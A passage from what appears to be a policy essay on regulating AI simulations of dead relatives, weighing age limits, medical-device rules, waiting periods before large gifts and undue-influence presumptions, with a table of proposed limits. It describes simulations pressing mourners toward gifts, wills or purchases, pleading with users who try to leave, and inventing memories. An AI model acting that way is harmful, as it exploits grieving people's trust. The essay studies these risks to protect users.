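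Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska also propose limiting the services to adults. Besides Turkle's work on toys, they cite research by the psychologist Jesse Bering and colleagues suggesting that even very young children believe the mind survives the body's death. A simulated mother who still answers messages would confirm that belief. The limit would protect children from every source of influence, but only on services that enforced it.

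A teenager alone at night could still use a general chatbot to simulate a dead parent. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that some users called it "absolute hell" when Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chat. A reasonable exception, though this is again an inference, would let children hear recordings that a parent made for them, since a recording can't generate new claims, such as that the parent is coming back.

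### Treating simulations as medical devices

Under Lindemann's proposal, a provider would have to show in trials that its simulation was harmless and helped people with prolonged grief disorder. Only patients with that diagnosis could use it. A psychologist or psychiatrist would supervise them, and they would not have constant access. Patient data rules would prohibit hidden advertising. The proposal would restrain the provider most, but a therapist might also notice a relative's meddling or a model's odd replies.

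*Postmortem avatars in grief therapy* describes how therapists might use these simulations. In the established "empty chair" exercise, a patient speaks to a chair as if the dead person were sitting in it, and a simulation could answer. Making the simulation could also be a form of art therapy, like putting together a scrapbook. The paper argues that a clinical setting reduces the risks but accepts that the evidence does not yet show that the treatment is safe or effective.

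Because the proposal requires a diagnosis, it would exclude most mourners. Symptoms must have lasted at least six months under the World Health Organization's rules, or twelve under the American ones, so nobody could use a simulation in the first weeks. About nine in ten people bereaved by a natural death would never qualify.

Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska call the proposal "too narrow and too restrictive". It covers only simulations meant to help with grief, and Bianca wasn't grieving. The proposal would at least require trials. But these trials would normally measure grief, so they could miss a simulation that relieved a widow's symptoms while making her more likely to do whatever it suggested.

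### Large gifts and wills

The remaining limits are inferences from the court cases. One is to require a waiting period and independent advice before a mourner can make a large gift to the provider or anyone else who controls the simulation. Unlike Ruth's solicitor, the adviser would have to ask about the simulation.

Jane Lyon had known Home for a week when she signed away £24,000, so a month's delay might have helped, though it might not have, because she was still giving him money four months later. A delay protects people who act in haste better than people who are devoted. Margaret, for example, had talked to Alan for eight months before he asked for £40,000.

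Henry Morley's case suggests that a week without the simulation might help more than a month with continued access to it. He changed his will within days of his companion's departure and backed down when the man returned. The week would be hard for some mourners, which is a reason to require it only for gifts that would change how they live.

The other limit is a legal presumption of undue influence against any controller who benefits. It would go further than English law by covering wills and by not requiring proof of a relationship of trust. Anna would only have to show that Peter controlled "Father" and gained from the new will. Peter would then have to prove that his mother had decided freely, and produce the records. Spitale and Germani come close to this when they propose that companies owe "fiduciary-like duties" to the dead and to users, meaning duties to act in their interests much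 as a trustee must.

The people most likely to set up a simulation for an old woman are her children, who are also her likely heirs. If helping to set one up were enough to put an inheritance under challenge, an honest daughter could face a challenge because she had once helped her mother with an app. The rule would be fairer if it applied only when the person controlling the simulation gained from a gift or will made after the simulation began. Even then, it would not help when the simulation produces a wish the dead person never expressed and the money goes to a charity unconnected to that person.

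| Limit | Origin | Works mainly against | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selling in the dead person's voice | Published | Provider, advertisers | Hints that mention no product |
| Leaving the role for money, wills, votes and medicine | Inferred; published for pets | All five sources, if someone audits the provider | Wishes mentioned months earlier |
| Marking or refusing invented memories | Published | The model itself | Mourners forget the label |
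| Third-person speech | Published as an option | None reliably | Mourners may ignore it |
| No unprompted contact | Published | Provider, the dead person's instructions | Anything in a conversation the mourner starts |
| Easy exit, planned ending and export | Mostly published | Provider | Untested |
| Record of changes to the instructions | Inferred, from related proposals | Relatives, outsiders | Retraining leaves no readable line |
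| Consent from both sides | Published | The dead person's instructions, strangers | Doesn't cover what the model writes |
| Adults only | Published | All five, for children | General chatbots |
| Medical-device rules | Published | Provider | Excludes most mourners |
| Delay and advice before large gifts | Inferred | Provider, relatives | Lasting devotion |
| Presumption against a controller who benefits | Inferred | Provider, relatives | Gifts to people who control nothing |

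### The case against strict rules

Adults may mourn as they like, and other people have often been wrong about what is healthy. *Postmortem avatars in grief therapy* cites research in which bereaved people hid their continuing bonds with the dead for fear that family and friends would think them unwell. Ideas of healthy grief also vary between cultures. Morris and Brubaker mention that the Māori regard ancestors as guardians who support their descendants. A regulator who considered it a symptom to take a dead grandmother's advice would impose one culture's idea of grief on everyone else.

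This is a good argument against requiring a diagnosis or making everyone use the third person, but a poor one against keeping a record of changes, because Ruth chose to hear from a simulation of her husband and never chose to hear from Peter. It is also a poor argument against restricting advertising, since a mourner who wants the simulation of her mother to recommend delivery companies could presumably ask for it.

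Strict rules could also push mourners toward worse alternatives. *Postmortem avatars in grief therapy* distinguishes explicit services (such as You, Only Virtual) from covert ones (such as Replika). Rules on consent or medical approval would bind the explicit services, which probably have the fewest users. A widow who failed to qualify could immediately paste her husband's letters into a general chatbot and have it imitate him. To stop her, the provider would have to infer from her messages that the character was a real man who had died, which would mean monitoring mourners' private conversations on a large scale.

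Some limits avoid this problem because they don't depend on who the character is. A ban on paid recommendations, on pleading with users who want to leave, and on sending unprompted messages by default could apply to every companion chatbot, whether it plays an invented girlfriend or a user's dead mother. Spitale and Germani want much stricter design but think banning the technology may be neither feasible nor necessary.

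Finally, a rule can hurt people if it takes effect suddenly. Lindemann expects an abrupt stop to be extremely distressing and thinks it may make mourners feel thrown back to an earlier stage of grief. When Replika removed erotic roleplay in February 2023, users described their companions as "lobotomized", and after the Soulmate app shut down later that year, some held digital funerals. Poonsiriwong and colleagues therefore want companies to assess how users are likely to experience a change before making it, and to phase it in.

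A change required by law needs the same care. If a new rule turned Alan into a narrator overnight, Margaret might spend months trying to get the old Alan back.
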